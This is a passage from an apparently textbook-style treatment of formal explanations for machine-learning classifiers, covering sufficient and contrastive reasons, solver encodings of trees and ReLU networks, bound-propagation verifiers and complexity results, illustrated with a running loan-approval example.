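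Some counterexamples also describe people who can't exist, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tried to exclude them with rules learned from the data. Their program learns rules that predict each feature from the others and keeps those with no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The solver can then return only counterexamples that obey every rule. For the loan rule, if no applicant with a guarantor had debt, C could not exist and A's guarantor alone would be sufficient.

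Yu and colleagues applied this to three kinds of models trained on 62 versions of 24 datasets. They counted an explanation as correct if its features were sufficient, even if some were unnecessary:

| Model | LIME: without rules | with rules | Anchors: without rules | with rules | SHAP: without rules | with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 6.1% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 73.9% | 49.5% | 91.7% |
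| Boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Two-valued neural networks | 8.2% | 47.9% | 6.6% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 95.0% |

The rules make a large difference, especially for Anchors, so much of the apparent failure in the earlier check may have come from including people who could not exist. SHAP's figures are high partly because Yu and colleagues included every feature whose score supported the decision. Longer lists are more likely to be sufficient, and a list of all the features always is. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that a solver could remove.

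The rules can be wrong. They were right more than 99% of the time on average on data that had not been used to learn them, but Yu and colleagues used almost 2,000 rules per dataset, so a real person could easily break at least one. The solver would then ignore her as a possible counterexample. The true share of correct explanations probably lies between the results of the two checks, because the check without rules considers people who can't exist and the check with rules overlooks some who can.

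### What a sample can rule out

Someone who has only queries can't use a solver, but she can draw random inputs that match the explanation and look for exceptions. Suppose she draws 3,000 independently and finds none. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 0.1%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. More generally, n samples without a failure give a bound of roughly 3/n.

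This bound doesn't depend on the number of features or the type of model, which is an advantage over a proof. But it applies only to the distribution she sampled from, and only if she chose the explanation before drawing the samples. If she tests 20 rules that each fail 0.1% of the time, with 3,000 new samples for each, about one will pass by chance.

Nor can sampling show that there are no exceptions. If 20 yes/no features are free to vary, they have 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. Suppose that all are equally likely and exactly one is an exception. The probability that 1,000 random samples miss it is

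(1 − 1/2²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

If only one of about a million input combinations is an exception, an analyst would need about 3.1 million random samples to have a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many queries as trying every combination once. A bank can ignore that case when estimating its overall error rate, but not if it has told a regulator that it never refuses anyone with an income, because a single such refusal makes the statement false.

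All of this assumes that the model wasn't designed to defeat the test. People can deliberately build a model so that explanations that rely on sampling are misleading, a weakness that Yu and colleagues also mention.

### When scores are no better than guessing

Even exact scores may leave out what the analyst wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values, and linearity extends their additivity to weighted sums of models.

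The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a "moderately rich" class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, people who infer a model's behaviour from its scores may do no better than chance. This applies to several common tasks: describing how the model behaves near an input, finding features that it shouldn't rely on, and advising someone how to get a different decision.

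A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose x is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and compare the models f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x. At x = 0.5, both output 0.5, which is also the average output of each, so by completeness the SHAP score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both. But a slightly higher x would raise the output of f and lower that of g, so someone who thinks the two models equally likely cannot tell from the score whether the output would rise or fall. If she knew that the output never falls as x rises, she could rule out g, which is why the theorem needs a rich enough class of models.

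The two banks that give A identical integrated gradients pose the same problem. She can't tell from the scores whether her guarantor alone would be enough. She could find out by submitting C's application, because only the bank that ignores debt would approve it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of approach. Once the analyst has defined her task concretely, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

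The theorem shows that scores can fail, but not how often they fail for the models people actually train. An analyst may also know enough about a model to escape the theorem's assumptions, though a model's simplicity alone may not be enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a later paper on explanations that score groups of features, claims that attribution can be impossible even for extremely simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It presents this as a bleaker result than the earlier theorem and proposes scoring the group as a whole. In A's case, one could give a single score to her guarantor and lack of debt, which secure her loan only together. The paper also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which seems unfair because they advise querying the model directly.

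### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation leaves its reader with a less complex set of possible models. They measure the set's complexity by its *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well the models in it can fit random labels.

The answer depends on what she already knows. If she knows that the model is linear, its gradient and one output reveal the whole model. If it may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one point could belong entirely to a wiggle and is uninformative about the rest. The main results are:

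| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradients are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (none) | a decision tree of any depth |
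| Some input with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest input with a different decision | (none) | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for gradients, since SHAP uses outputs from across the input space. But for numerical features, the scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the original input. A deep enough tree can assign any outputs to almost any other inputs, in regions too small to change the scores. Two trees can therefore have identical SHAP scores but give different outputs for nearly every applicant in a sample.

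Only an anchor with no exceptions rules out every model that decides differently anywhere in the region it covers. Sampling alone cannot prove that an anchor has no exceptions, or that an alternative input is the nearest one.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations give a reader no tangible information about a complex model unless the developer adds something, and they doubt that such explanations are appropriate under the EU's AI Act. This is too sweeping. As they acknowledge, their measure doesn't capture how much an explanation reveals, and it concerns what the reader learns about the model as a whole. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, which a person may learn without being able to predict what the model would do for anyone else.

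### Reasons proved only over a dataset

An analyst can prove something about a fixed set of records even when she can't prove anything about the whole input space. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) defines a dataset-based reason as a minimal set of values such that every record in the dataset with those values gets the same decision. Finding one requires only the records and the model's decisions on them, so the method works for any model.

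This method is also fast. The analyst starts with all the values of the input and tries dropping them one at a time, checking the records after each attempt. With n features and m records, this takes on the order of mn² steps. For 50 features and 10,000 records, that is about 25 million steps, whereas 50 yes/no features have more than 10¹⁵ possible combinations of values.

A reason that holds for every record in a dataset may fail for other inputs. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a model outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are both present or features 3 and 4 are both present. None of the six records has feature 1 without feature 2. Feature 1 alone is therefore a dataset-based reason for a yes, but the model would output no for an input that had only feature 1.

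Dataset-based reasons can contradict each other. If the bank's records include every kind of applicant except C's, "has a guarantor" is a dataset-based reason for B's approval, and "has debt and no income" is one for refusing an applicant who also lacks a guarantor. Both reasons fit C when she applies. Sufficient reasons proved over the whole input space can't conflict in this way, a property that Cooper and Amgoud call coherence.

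A dataset-based reason is right for a question about the records, such as whether the bank has ever refused anyone with a guarantor. To use it for future applicants, the analyst can test it on new records. The same 3/n bound applies if these are a random sample of the people who will apply. She can't test it on the old records, because she chose the reason to fit them.

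## Proving an explanation from the model's formal representation

To prove that a reason also holds for applicants outside the bank's records, the analyst has to write the model as constraints and have a solver search all possible inputs for an exception. The same kind of search finds contrastive explanations.

### Writing a model as constraints

The constraints have to allow exactly those combinations of input and output that the model produces. Decision trees are the easiest case, because each path is already a rule. The loan tree that tests guarantor first has two paths that end in a refusal: "guarantor, debt, no income" and "no guarantor, no income". An applicant gets the loan if she follows neither of them, which means that

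(no guarantor OR no debt OR income) AND (guarantor OR income)

*A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) converts trees with yes/no tests in this way. Each bracket is a *clause*, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. SAT solvers take a list of clauses as input.

A random forest is a collection of trees that each cast one vote, and the majority wins. Its constraints describe each tree separately and then count the votes. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give a recipe for turning any rule made of alternatives into a forest, which for the loan rule needs three trees. The first votes to approve anyone with an income, the second anyone with a guarantor and no debt, and the third everyone. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ stand for votes to approve, a majority means that

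(y₁ OR y₂) AND (y₁ OR y₃) AND (y₂ OR y₃)

Since y₃ is always true, only the first clause matters, and it is the loan rule again.

In boosted trees, each leaf holds a number instead of a vote. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote one rule for each path in their 2019 check of LIME and Anchors. In their small animal classifier, the tree for amphibians asks only whether the animal has a tail:

- tail → r = −0.0547
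- no tail → r = 0.0079

Further constraints add up the scores of all the trees for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. This model has only one tree per class. The pit viper scores 0.0290 as a reptile and between −0.0552 and −0.0537 as anything else, so the model classifies it as a reptile. Because the constraints contain sums of decimal numbers, Ignatiev and colleagues used an SMT solver, whereas Izza and Marques-Silva needed only a SAT solver for majority votes.

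For numerical features, the encoding also gives each threshold test its own yes/no variable and ties it to the feature's value. If one tree tests whether income is below €2,000 and another tests whether it is below €1,500, the arithmetic constraints prevent the solver from making the second test true and the first false. A feature with several categories gets one yes/no variable per category, and a constraint makes exactly one of them true.

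### A ReLU unit as linear constraints

A neural network has no paths to list. Most of its calculations are weighted sums, which solvers for linear constraints accept directly, but ReLU(t) = max(0, t) has a bend at zero. In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues handled the bend with an encoding by Fischetti and Jo. It writes the unit's input t as the difference between two numbers, y and s, neither of which may be negative, and adds a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

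- t = y − s
- if z = 1, then y = 0
- if z = 0, then s = 0

Here y is the unit's output and s is the amount by which its input falls below zero. Without z, the solver could satisfy t = −1 with y = 5 and s = 6, and the output would be wrong. With z, either y or s has to be zero, so the only solution is y = 0 and s = 1.

The small network that reproduces the loan rule, 1 − ReLU(1 − income − ReLU(guarantor − debt)), has two such units:

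- guarantor − debt = y₁ − s₁
- 1 − income − y₁ = y₂ − s₂
- output = 1 − y₂

For applicant A, who has an income, a guarantor and no debt, the first line gives y₁ = 1. The second line then equals −1, so y₂ = 0 and the output is 1, which means approve. For applicant C, who has a guarantor and debt but no income, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, so the output is 0. A larger network needs the same constraints for every unit. Many classification networks end with a softmax layer, which turns the scores into probabilities. The encoding can omit this layer because it never changes which class scores highest.

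Some solvers do not accept if-then constraints. The analyst can instead write y ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ Mz, where M is at least as large as y or s can be. She has to find such an M first, and a needlessly large one makes the solver's search harder.

### What a solver returns

When no values satisfy all the constraints, a SAT or SMT solver reports that they are *unsatisfiable*, and a mixed-integer solver reports that the problem is infeasible. A mixed-integer solver can also look for the solution that maximizes or minimizes a quantity.

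To prove that everyone with an income gets the loan, the analyst adds "income" and "refused" to the model's constraints. A refusal would require one of the loan tree's two clauses to be false, but both contain "income", so both are true. These constraints together are therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the claim.

She could instead use a mixed-integer solver to minimise the total of the single neuron that can replace the loan rule. With income fixed at yes, the lowest possible total is 1. The threshold is 0.5, so this proves the same claim and also shows that the applicant clears the threshold by at least 0.5.

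Many solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. Suppose the analyst fixes all three of A's answers and asks the solver for a refusal. A core that contains only "income" from A's answers would show at once that the other two are unnecessary. However, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that the methods that need the least computation do not guarantee a small core, so the solver might return all three answers. Other methods return cores from which nothing can be removed, but they typically need much more computation.

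### Both definitions as one query

As before, v is the application to explain, x is any possible application and κ(x) is the decision on x. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if

∀x: [ ⋀ᵢ∈S (xᵢ = vᵢ) ] → κ(x) = κ(v)

and can change the decision if

∃x: [ ⋀ᵢ∉S (xᵢ = vᵢ) ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and ⋀ joins a whole list of conditions with "and". The minimal sets that meet the first condition are the sufficient reasons, and those that meet the second are the contrastive explanations. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) points out that if there are more than two classes, the analyst can require κ(x) to be a particular class instead of requiring only κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

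One query tests both conditions. The solver gets the model's constraints, the values of the features in S and the requirement that the decision be different. If these are unsatisfiable, S is sufficient. If the solver finds a solution, the features outside S can change the decision. For A, the eight possible queries give these answers:

| Answers held fixed | Refused applicant with these answers | What follows |
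|---|---|---|
| none | exists | Changing all three can reverse the decision |
| income | none | **Income is sufficient** |
| guarantor | C | **Changing income and debt can reverse it** |
| no debt | one who answers no to everything | **Changing income and guarantor can reverse it** |
| income, guarantor | none | Sufficient, but the guarantor is unnecessary |
| income, no debt | none | Sufficient, but the lack of debt is unnecessary |
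| guarantor, no debt | none | **Guarantor and no debt are sufficient** |
| all three | none | Sufficient, but not minimal |

The entries in bold are her two sufficient reasons and her two contrastive explanations.

This query has the same form as the older problem of finding out why a set of constraints is contradictory. Marques-Silva treats the model and the different decision as *hard* constraints, which the solver must satisfy, and the applicant's answers as *soft* constraints, which it may drop. Together they are always contradictory, because the model cannot give a different decision on the same application. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of soft constraints that still contradicts the hard ones, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal ends the contradiction. A set is minimal if no member is superfluous. Fast programs already existed for finding both kinds of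 set, and they can compute explanations with little modification.

### Dropping one feature at a time

With 50 features, there are more than 10¹⁵ sets to query. To find one sufficient reason, though, the analyst needs only 50 queries. She uses the *deletion algorithm*:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the application.
2. Choose a feature, free it, and have the solver look for a different decision.
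3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat the last two steps until every feature has had its turn.

The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. Which one it is can depend on the order. Here are two runs for A:

| Run | Feature freed | Answers still fixed | Refused applicant found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income | guarantor, no debt | none | leave free |
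| | guarantor | no debt | one who answers no to everything | fix again |
| | debt | guarantor | C | fix again |
| 2 | debt | income, guarantor | none | leave free |
| | guarantor | income | none | leave free |
| | income | none | C, for example | fix again |

The first run returns "guarantor and no debt", and the second returns "income".

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once. In the first run, it kept the guarantor because lack of debt alone did not guarantee approval. Freeing more answers after that could only have weakened the guarantee, because more applicants would have matched the answers that were still fixed. A feature that was necessary when the algorithm tested it is therefore still necessary at the end.

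A single decision tree doesn't need a solver for these queries. Marques-Silva describes a method that checks whether the fixed values rule out every path to a different output. Both paths to a refusal in the loan tree require "no income", so fixing A's income rules them both out.

The order matters more when there are many features. Ignatiev and colleagues explained why a network recognised a handwritten digit, first by trying to free the pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right. The remaining reason consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. It was correct, but they conceded that it gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognised the digit. When they started with the pixels farthest from the centre, they got a different, equally correct reason.

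According to Kolárik and colleagues, the scores from an indirect explanation such as LIME or SHAP can set the order in which the algorithm tries to free features, starting with the least important. This often leads to a shorter reason. Misleading scores may make the reason longer or slower to find, but it is still sufficient because the solver checks every step.

The algorithm can also test several features at once. If all the features in a long list can be freed together, one query is enough to drop them. If not, the algorithm halves the list until it finds a feature that has to stay. For m features and a longest sufficient reason of k features, this takes on the order of k × log m queries. For an image with 784 pixels and a reason of ten pixels, that is roughly 100 queries instead of 784. But if the reason contains most of the pixels, testing them one at a time takes fewer queries.

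To find a contrastive explanation, the analyst works in the opposite direction. She starts with every feature free, which allows a different decision, and fixes features one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if a different decision remains possible. For A, she can't fix income, because nobody with an income is refused. She can fix the guarantor, because C also has one and is refused. If she then fixed the lack of debt, nobody with those answers would be refused, so debt has to stay free too, and the explanation is "income and debt".

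### Each kind of explanation determines the other

A's sufficient reasons are {income} and {guarantor, debt}, and her contrastive explanations are {income, guarantor} and {income, debt}. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with each sufficient reason, and would not if either of its features were removed. For example, {income, guarantor} would share nothing with the first reason without income, and nothing with the second without guarantor.

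A *hitting set* of a list of sets shares at least one feature with every set in the list, and it is minimal if removing any feature stops it from being a hitting set. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. For example, the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations {income, guarantor} and {income, debt} are {income} and {guarantor, debt}. The second set needs both features because guarantor is not in {income, debt} and debt is not in {income, guarantor}.

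Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this for any model that can be written in logic. They built on the work of Raymond Reiter, who in the 1980s studied how to find the faulty parts of a system from a description of how it should behave. The argument is short:

- Suppose a contrastive explanation shared no feature with some sufficient reason. Changing only the features in the contrastive explanation would leave the whole sufficient reason in place, so the decision could not change. This is a contradiction.
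- Suppose a set H shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. The features outside H could then change the decision, so they would include a contrastive explanation. But H would share no feature with it, which is again a contradiction.

The rest follows from minimality, because removing a superfluous feature from either kind of set would leave a smaller set that still has the required property.

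It follows that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this as a separate result. So the analyst can also prove that a feature is relevant by finding a contrastive explanation that contains it. B's debt is in neither list, so no correct explanation of either kind will mention it.

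The relationship can also reduce the number of queries. If changing one feature on its own reverses the decision, every sufficient reason must contain that feature. Izza and Marques-Silva use a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from four features. For one patient, changing either blocked arteries or chest pain alone reverses the prediction, so every sufficient reason must contain both. The two together are sufficient, so they are the only sufficient reason and there is no need to search for others.

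It also provides a way to find the shortest sufficient reason, which the deletion algorithm can miss. The algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues repeatedly guesses a reason and learns from each counterexample. For A, it could proceed as follows:

1. It starts with the empty set. The solver returns the applicant who answers no to everything. She differs from A in income and guarantor, so any sufficient reason must contain one of these.
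2. The smallest sets that meet this requirement are {income} and {guarantor}. Suppose the algorithm tries the guarantor. The solver returns C, who differs from A in income and debt, so a sufficient reason must also contain one of those.
3. The only single feature that meets both requirements is income. The solver finds no refused applicant with an income, so income is a sufficient reason, and no shorter one exists.

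Finding a shortest reason usually takes much more work and may not shorten the explanation much. On the congressional voting data, the average length fell from 4.6 votes to 3.5. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that the improvement was worth the time. However, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that working through contrastive explanations is often more efficient than searching for a shortest reason directly.

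### Searching for a counterfactual from outside

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, while a counterfactual also gives their new values. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to find counterfactuals without a formal representation of the model, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their method looks for an input x′ that makes

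λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(v, x′)

as small as possible. Here f is the model's output, y′ is the output that the applicant wants, and d is the distance between her application and the altered one. The number λ determines how much the output counts compared with the distance, and the method raises it until the output is close enough to y′. If gradients are available, they tell the search which way to move.

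One run of the model is enough to prove that a suggested change works. Suppose a woman has debt but neither an income nor a guarantor, and a search based on the model's behaviour suggests that she find a guarantor and pay off her debt. The analyst submits the altered application, and the bank approves it. Two more runs show that neither change is enough alone, so the suggestion is also a contrastive explanation.

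But it isn't the smallest change, because an income alone would have got her the loan. On a form with 50 yes/no questions, the analyst would have to try 50 single changes and 1,225 pairs to rule out anything smaller than three changes. If the form asks for amounts of money, no number of runs is enough. With a formal representation, the analyst can use a mixed-integer solver to minimise the number of changed answers, or the distance in euros, among all approved applications. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no approved application is nearer than the one it found.

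A search from outside can also miss a counterfactual that exists. Suppose the woman has no prospect of an income, so the search may change only her other two answers. In the loan network, her guarantor and debt enter through ReLU(guarantor − debt), which is ReLU(−1) for her. A slight change to either leaves this unit at zero, so both gradients are zero and a search that follows them never changes her answers. A solver that keeps her income fixed at "no" would find the counterfactual in which she has a guarantor and no debt. If no counterfactual existed, the solver would prove that, which a failed search from outside cannot do.

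### Bounding a network's output

A network can have too many units for a general solver, so researchers have built verifiers specifically for networks. Their basic technique is *bound propagation*, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

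Take a network with three inputs between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₃ − x₁)
- s = h₁ − h₂

The model outputs yes if s is above 0. At the input (1, 1, 0), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so s is 2 and the output is yes.

To test whether x₁ = 1 is sufficient, the verifier lets x₂ and x₃ range from 0 to 1. The first unit receives 1 + x₂, so h₁ lies between 1 and 2. The second receives x₃ − 1, which is never positive, so h₂ is 0. So s lies between 1 and 2 for every such input, which proves that the answer stays yes.

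Now suppose the verifier frees x₁ and fixes x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The bounds on s become 0 and 2, which don't prove that s is always above 0. The verifier can then try inputs in the range, and it finds that s = 0 and the answer is no at (0, 1, 0). Changing x₁ alone therefore reverses the answer, so every sufficient reason must contain x₁. Since x₁ is also sufficient on its own, it is the only sufficient reason.

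Most of these verifiers were designed to test *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input never change the model's answer. Marques-Silva shows that this test closely matches a sufficiency check, because a small change that reverses the answer while some features stay fixed is also a counterexample to the claim that those features are sufficient near that input. The analyst can therefore use a robustness verifier inside the deletion algorithm and limit the search to a chosen perturbation radius. When each feature stays within 0.5 of its value in (1, 1, 0), h₁ is between 0.5 and 2 and h₂ is 0, so the answer is always yes and no feature has to stay fixed, although x₁ has to stay fixed when the search covers the whole input space.

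### Splitting the range when the bounds are too loose

Bound propagation can fail to prove a true claim because it treats the units as if they varied independently. Consider a second network, in which two units both equal the same input x between 0 and 1:

s = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.1, where h₁ = h₂ = x

The true value of s is 0.5x + 0.1, which lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so s is always positive. But the verifier uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1. It therefore has to allow for h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which gives −0.4, and for h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which gives 1.1, even though neither combination can occur.

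The error shrinks if the verifier divides the range into smaller pieces. With eight equal pieces, the lower bound on the piece that starts at *a* is

a − 0.5(a + 0.125) + 0.1 = 0.5a + 0.0375

which is positive even for *a* = 0. The eight pieces together therefore prove that s is positive everywhere.

*Branch and bound* saves work by splitting only the pieces that still need it:

| Range of x | Bounds on s | Next step |
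|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 1.1 | split |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.85 | proved |
| 0 to 1/2 | −0.15 to 0.6 | split |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.1 to 0.475 | proved |
| 0 to 1/4 | −0.025 to 0.35 | split |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 0.1 to 0.2875 | proved |
| 0 to 1/8 | 0.0375 to 0.225 | proved |

Four pieces are enough for the proof. If the claim had been false, smaller pieces would also have helped the verifier find a counterexample.

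Splitting inputs becomes impractical when there are many of them, since dividing each of ten inputs into eighths gives more than a billion pieces. As Kolárik and colleagues explain, a verifier can split on the network's activations instead. It considers one case in which a ReLU unit is on and passes its input through unchanged, and another in which the unit is off and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear in each case, and linear programming gives the exact minimum. Bound propagation often determines in advance whether a unit is on or off. In the first network, fixing x₁ = 1 keeps h₁ on and h₂ off, so there is nothing left to split. A mixed-integer solver splits in much the same way, because each unit's variable z records whether the unit is on or off.

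Another remedy is to track how the units depend on the inputs. If the verifier records that h₁ and h₂ both equal x, it can simplify s to 0.5x + 0.1 before calculating any bounds and get the exact range without splitting. A ReLU unit that can be either on or off has no single linear formula, so many verifiers enclose it between straight lines. For example, if the input t ranges from −1 to 1, the output is at least 0, at least t and at most (t + 1)/2. These lines are less precise than the ReLU itself but preserve more information than a separate range for each unit.

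An incomplete verifier can still be useful in the deletion algorithm. If the verifier can't decide whether a feature may be free, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed. The resulting set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. For the second network, an algorithm using a verifier that didn't split the range would keep x in the explanation, although the answer is yes for every x.

### Ranges instead of exact values

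A sufficient reason that gives an exact value for a feature such as income can be true but almost useless. For example, "You got the loan because you earn exactly €2,317 a month" doesn't apply to someone who earns €2,318. The analyst can therefore look for ranges of values that guarantee the same decision.

Kolárik and colleagues use a network with three inputs between 0 and 4. It chooses class 1 if

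ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) ≥ 4 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

and class 2 otherwise. At (1, 1, 3), the left side is 5 and the right side is 0, so the network chooses class 1. Any two of the three input values form a sufficient reason, for example x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3.

One method starts from this reason and widens each value in turn into a range, as far as a solver can prove that the class stays the same. The order matters here too. Widening x₁ first lets it range from 1/6 to 4, but x₃ then can't go below 3. Widening x₃ first lets it range from 2 to 4, but x₁ then can't go below 1. Both results are correct, and neither contains the other.

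This happens because a high value of either input can make up for a low value of the other, which separate ranges can't represent. The inequality 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16 covers both results and holds exactly when x₁ and x₃ guarantee class 1 whatever x₂ is. Kolárik and colleagues call any formula that guarantees the class a *space explanation*. Their own example for this network, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, is simpler but covers fewer inputs.

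Their tool, SpEXplAIn, gets such formulas from the solver's proof that the applicant's exact values rule out a different decision. The proof may use only part of the information in those values. *Craig interpolation* uses the proof to extract a weaker condition on the inputs that follows from the exact values and still rules out a different decision. This condition is a valid explanation for everyone who meets it. But it can be a long combination of inequalities, and an applicant would probably find a minimum income easier to use, even if that covered fewer people.

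## Which models can be analysed formally, and at what cost

An analyst can prove explanations for any model that she can write as constraints, but the work varies greatly. For a linear model, she only has to sort the features. For a large image classifier, a proof can take hours and still cover only inputs very close to the original.

### How hard the problem is for each kind of model

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. For many problems, nobody knows such a method, but a solution is easy to check. Finding out whether a network ever refuses an applicant with an income may take a long search, yet one such applicant proves that it does. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way make up the class NP. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*,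 and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Problems at least this hard, whether or not they belong to NP, are *NP-hard*. Every known method for them takes exponentially long in the worst case. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*.

The deletion algorithm finds one sufficient reason with one check per feature, but finding a smallest one is harder. Suppose we want to know whether a decision based on 20 features has a sufficient reason with at most five. There are 21,700 sets to consider, and each may need its own NP-hard check to rule out every possible exception. Problems with this extra layer of difficulty belong to a class above NP called Σ₂ᵖ. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under standard assumptions,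 no method can always find a smallest reason for a neural network's decision with a number of verifier queries that grows only as a power of the network's size.

| Model | One sufficient reason | A smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tractable | Tractable |
| Decision tree | Tractable | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Additive network (one small network per feature) | At most one verifier query per feature | A number of verifier queries that grows at most in proportion to the model's size |
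| General neural network | At most one verifier query per feature, each NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

The single neuron that can replace the loan rule shows why linear models are easy to analyse. Applicant A's total is 3, and she gets the loan if it stays above 0.5, so it can fall by anything less than 2.5 points. Losing her guarantor would lower it by 1 point, taking on debt by 1 and losing her income by 2. To keep as few answers fixed as possible, the analyst frees them in order, starting with those that would lower the total least. Freeing the guarantor and the debt could lower it by 2 points, and freeing income as well could lower it by 4, so only income has to stay fixed. Sorting the features takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features, or "log-linearly", as Fernandes and Rocha (2026) put it in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*.

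For a decision tree, each check is quick and needs no solver. But the analyst may have to check exponentially many sets to be sure she has a smallest reason.

A random forest can be much harder to analyse than any of its trees. Izza and Marques-Silva show how to turn any rule made of alternatives into a forest, and deciding whether such a rule ever refuses anyone is NP-complete. A program that found sufficient reasons for forests would also decide this, because the sufficient reason for an approval is empty exactly when the forest approves everyone.

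### Why a hard problem can still be quick to solve

A hardness result is about the worst case. It gives us reason to expect every method to be slow on some models, but people may not use those models. In the solver check of LIME and Anchors described earlier, a query about a boosted-tree model took at most 1.33 seconds on average, although the problem is NP-hard.

In another example, Fernandes and Rocha study linear models with a *reject option*, which means that the model gives no decision when its score is too close to the boundary. Suppose the bank sends an applicant to a loan officer whenever the neuron's total lies between two thresholds. To explain why she was sent there, the analyst has to show that the total could not rise above the upper threshold or fall below the lower one. Each freed answer reduces the margin to both thresholds. An answer that reduces one margin only a little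 may reduce the other a lot, so sorting the answers once is no longer enough.

Fernandes and Rocha write the search for a smallest reason as an integer programming problem, which is NP-hard. They report that their method was consistently faster on ten public datasets than an older method based on linear programming, even though linear programming is tractable in theory and the older method doesn't guarantee a smallest reason.

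The time needed to prove something about a neural network depends heavily on how many units can switch between on and off across the inputs the proof covers, because each such unit can double the number of cases. A verifier may therefore check a large network quickly if the inputs are so similar that most units never switch.

### What the perturbation radius gives up

This is why researchers who explain neural networks now usually try to prove that a reason holds for inputs near the original one, rather than for every possible input. They restrict the "every x" in the definition of sufficiency to inputs in which each free feature is within a perturbation radius, ε, of its original value.

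The radius is often tiny. Bassan and colleagues used 0.01 for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and 0.001 for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. An ordinary digital image has 255 steps of brightness between black and white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, a radius of 0.01 is about two and a half steps, and 0.001 is a quarter of one. No other image stored in the ordinary format lies within 0.001 of the original. The proof still covers infinitely many inputs that the network could receive in principle, but it would not cover a sticker placed over part of the picture.

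The radius also affects how long the explanation is. When Bassan and colleagues increased it from 0.007 to 0.012 in a separate test on digits, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels and the average time rose from 53 to 110 seconds. An explanation may therefore be short because the radius is small rather than because the decision is simple, and two explanations with different radii aren't comparable. An explanation proved for one radius also holds for any smaller radius, but may not hold for a larger one.

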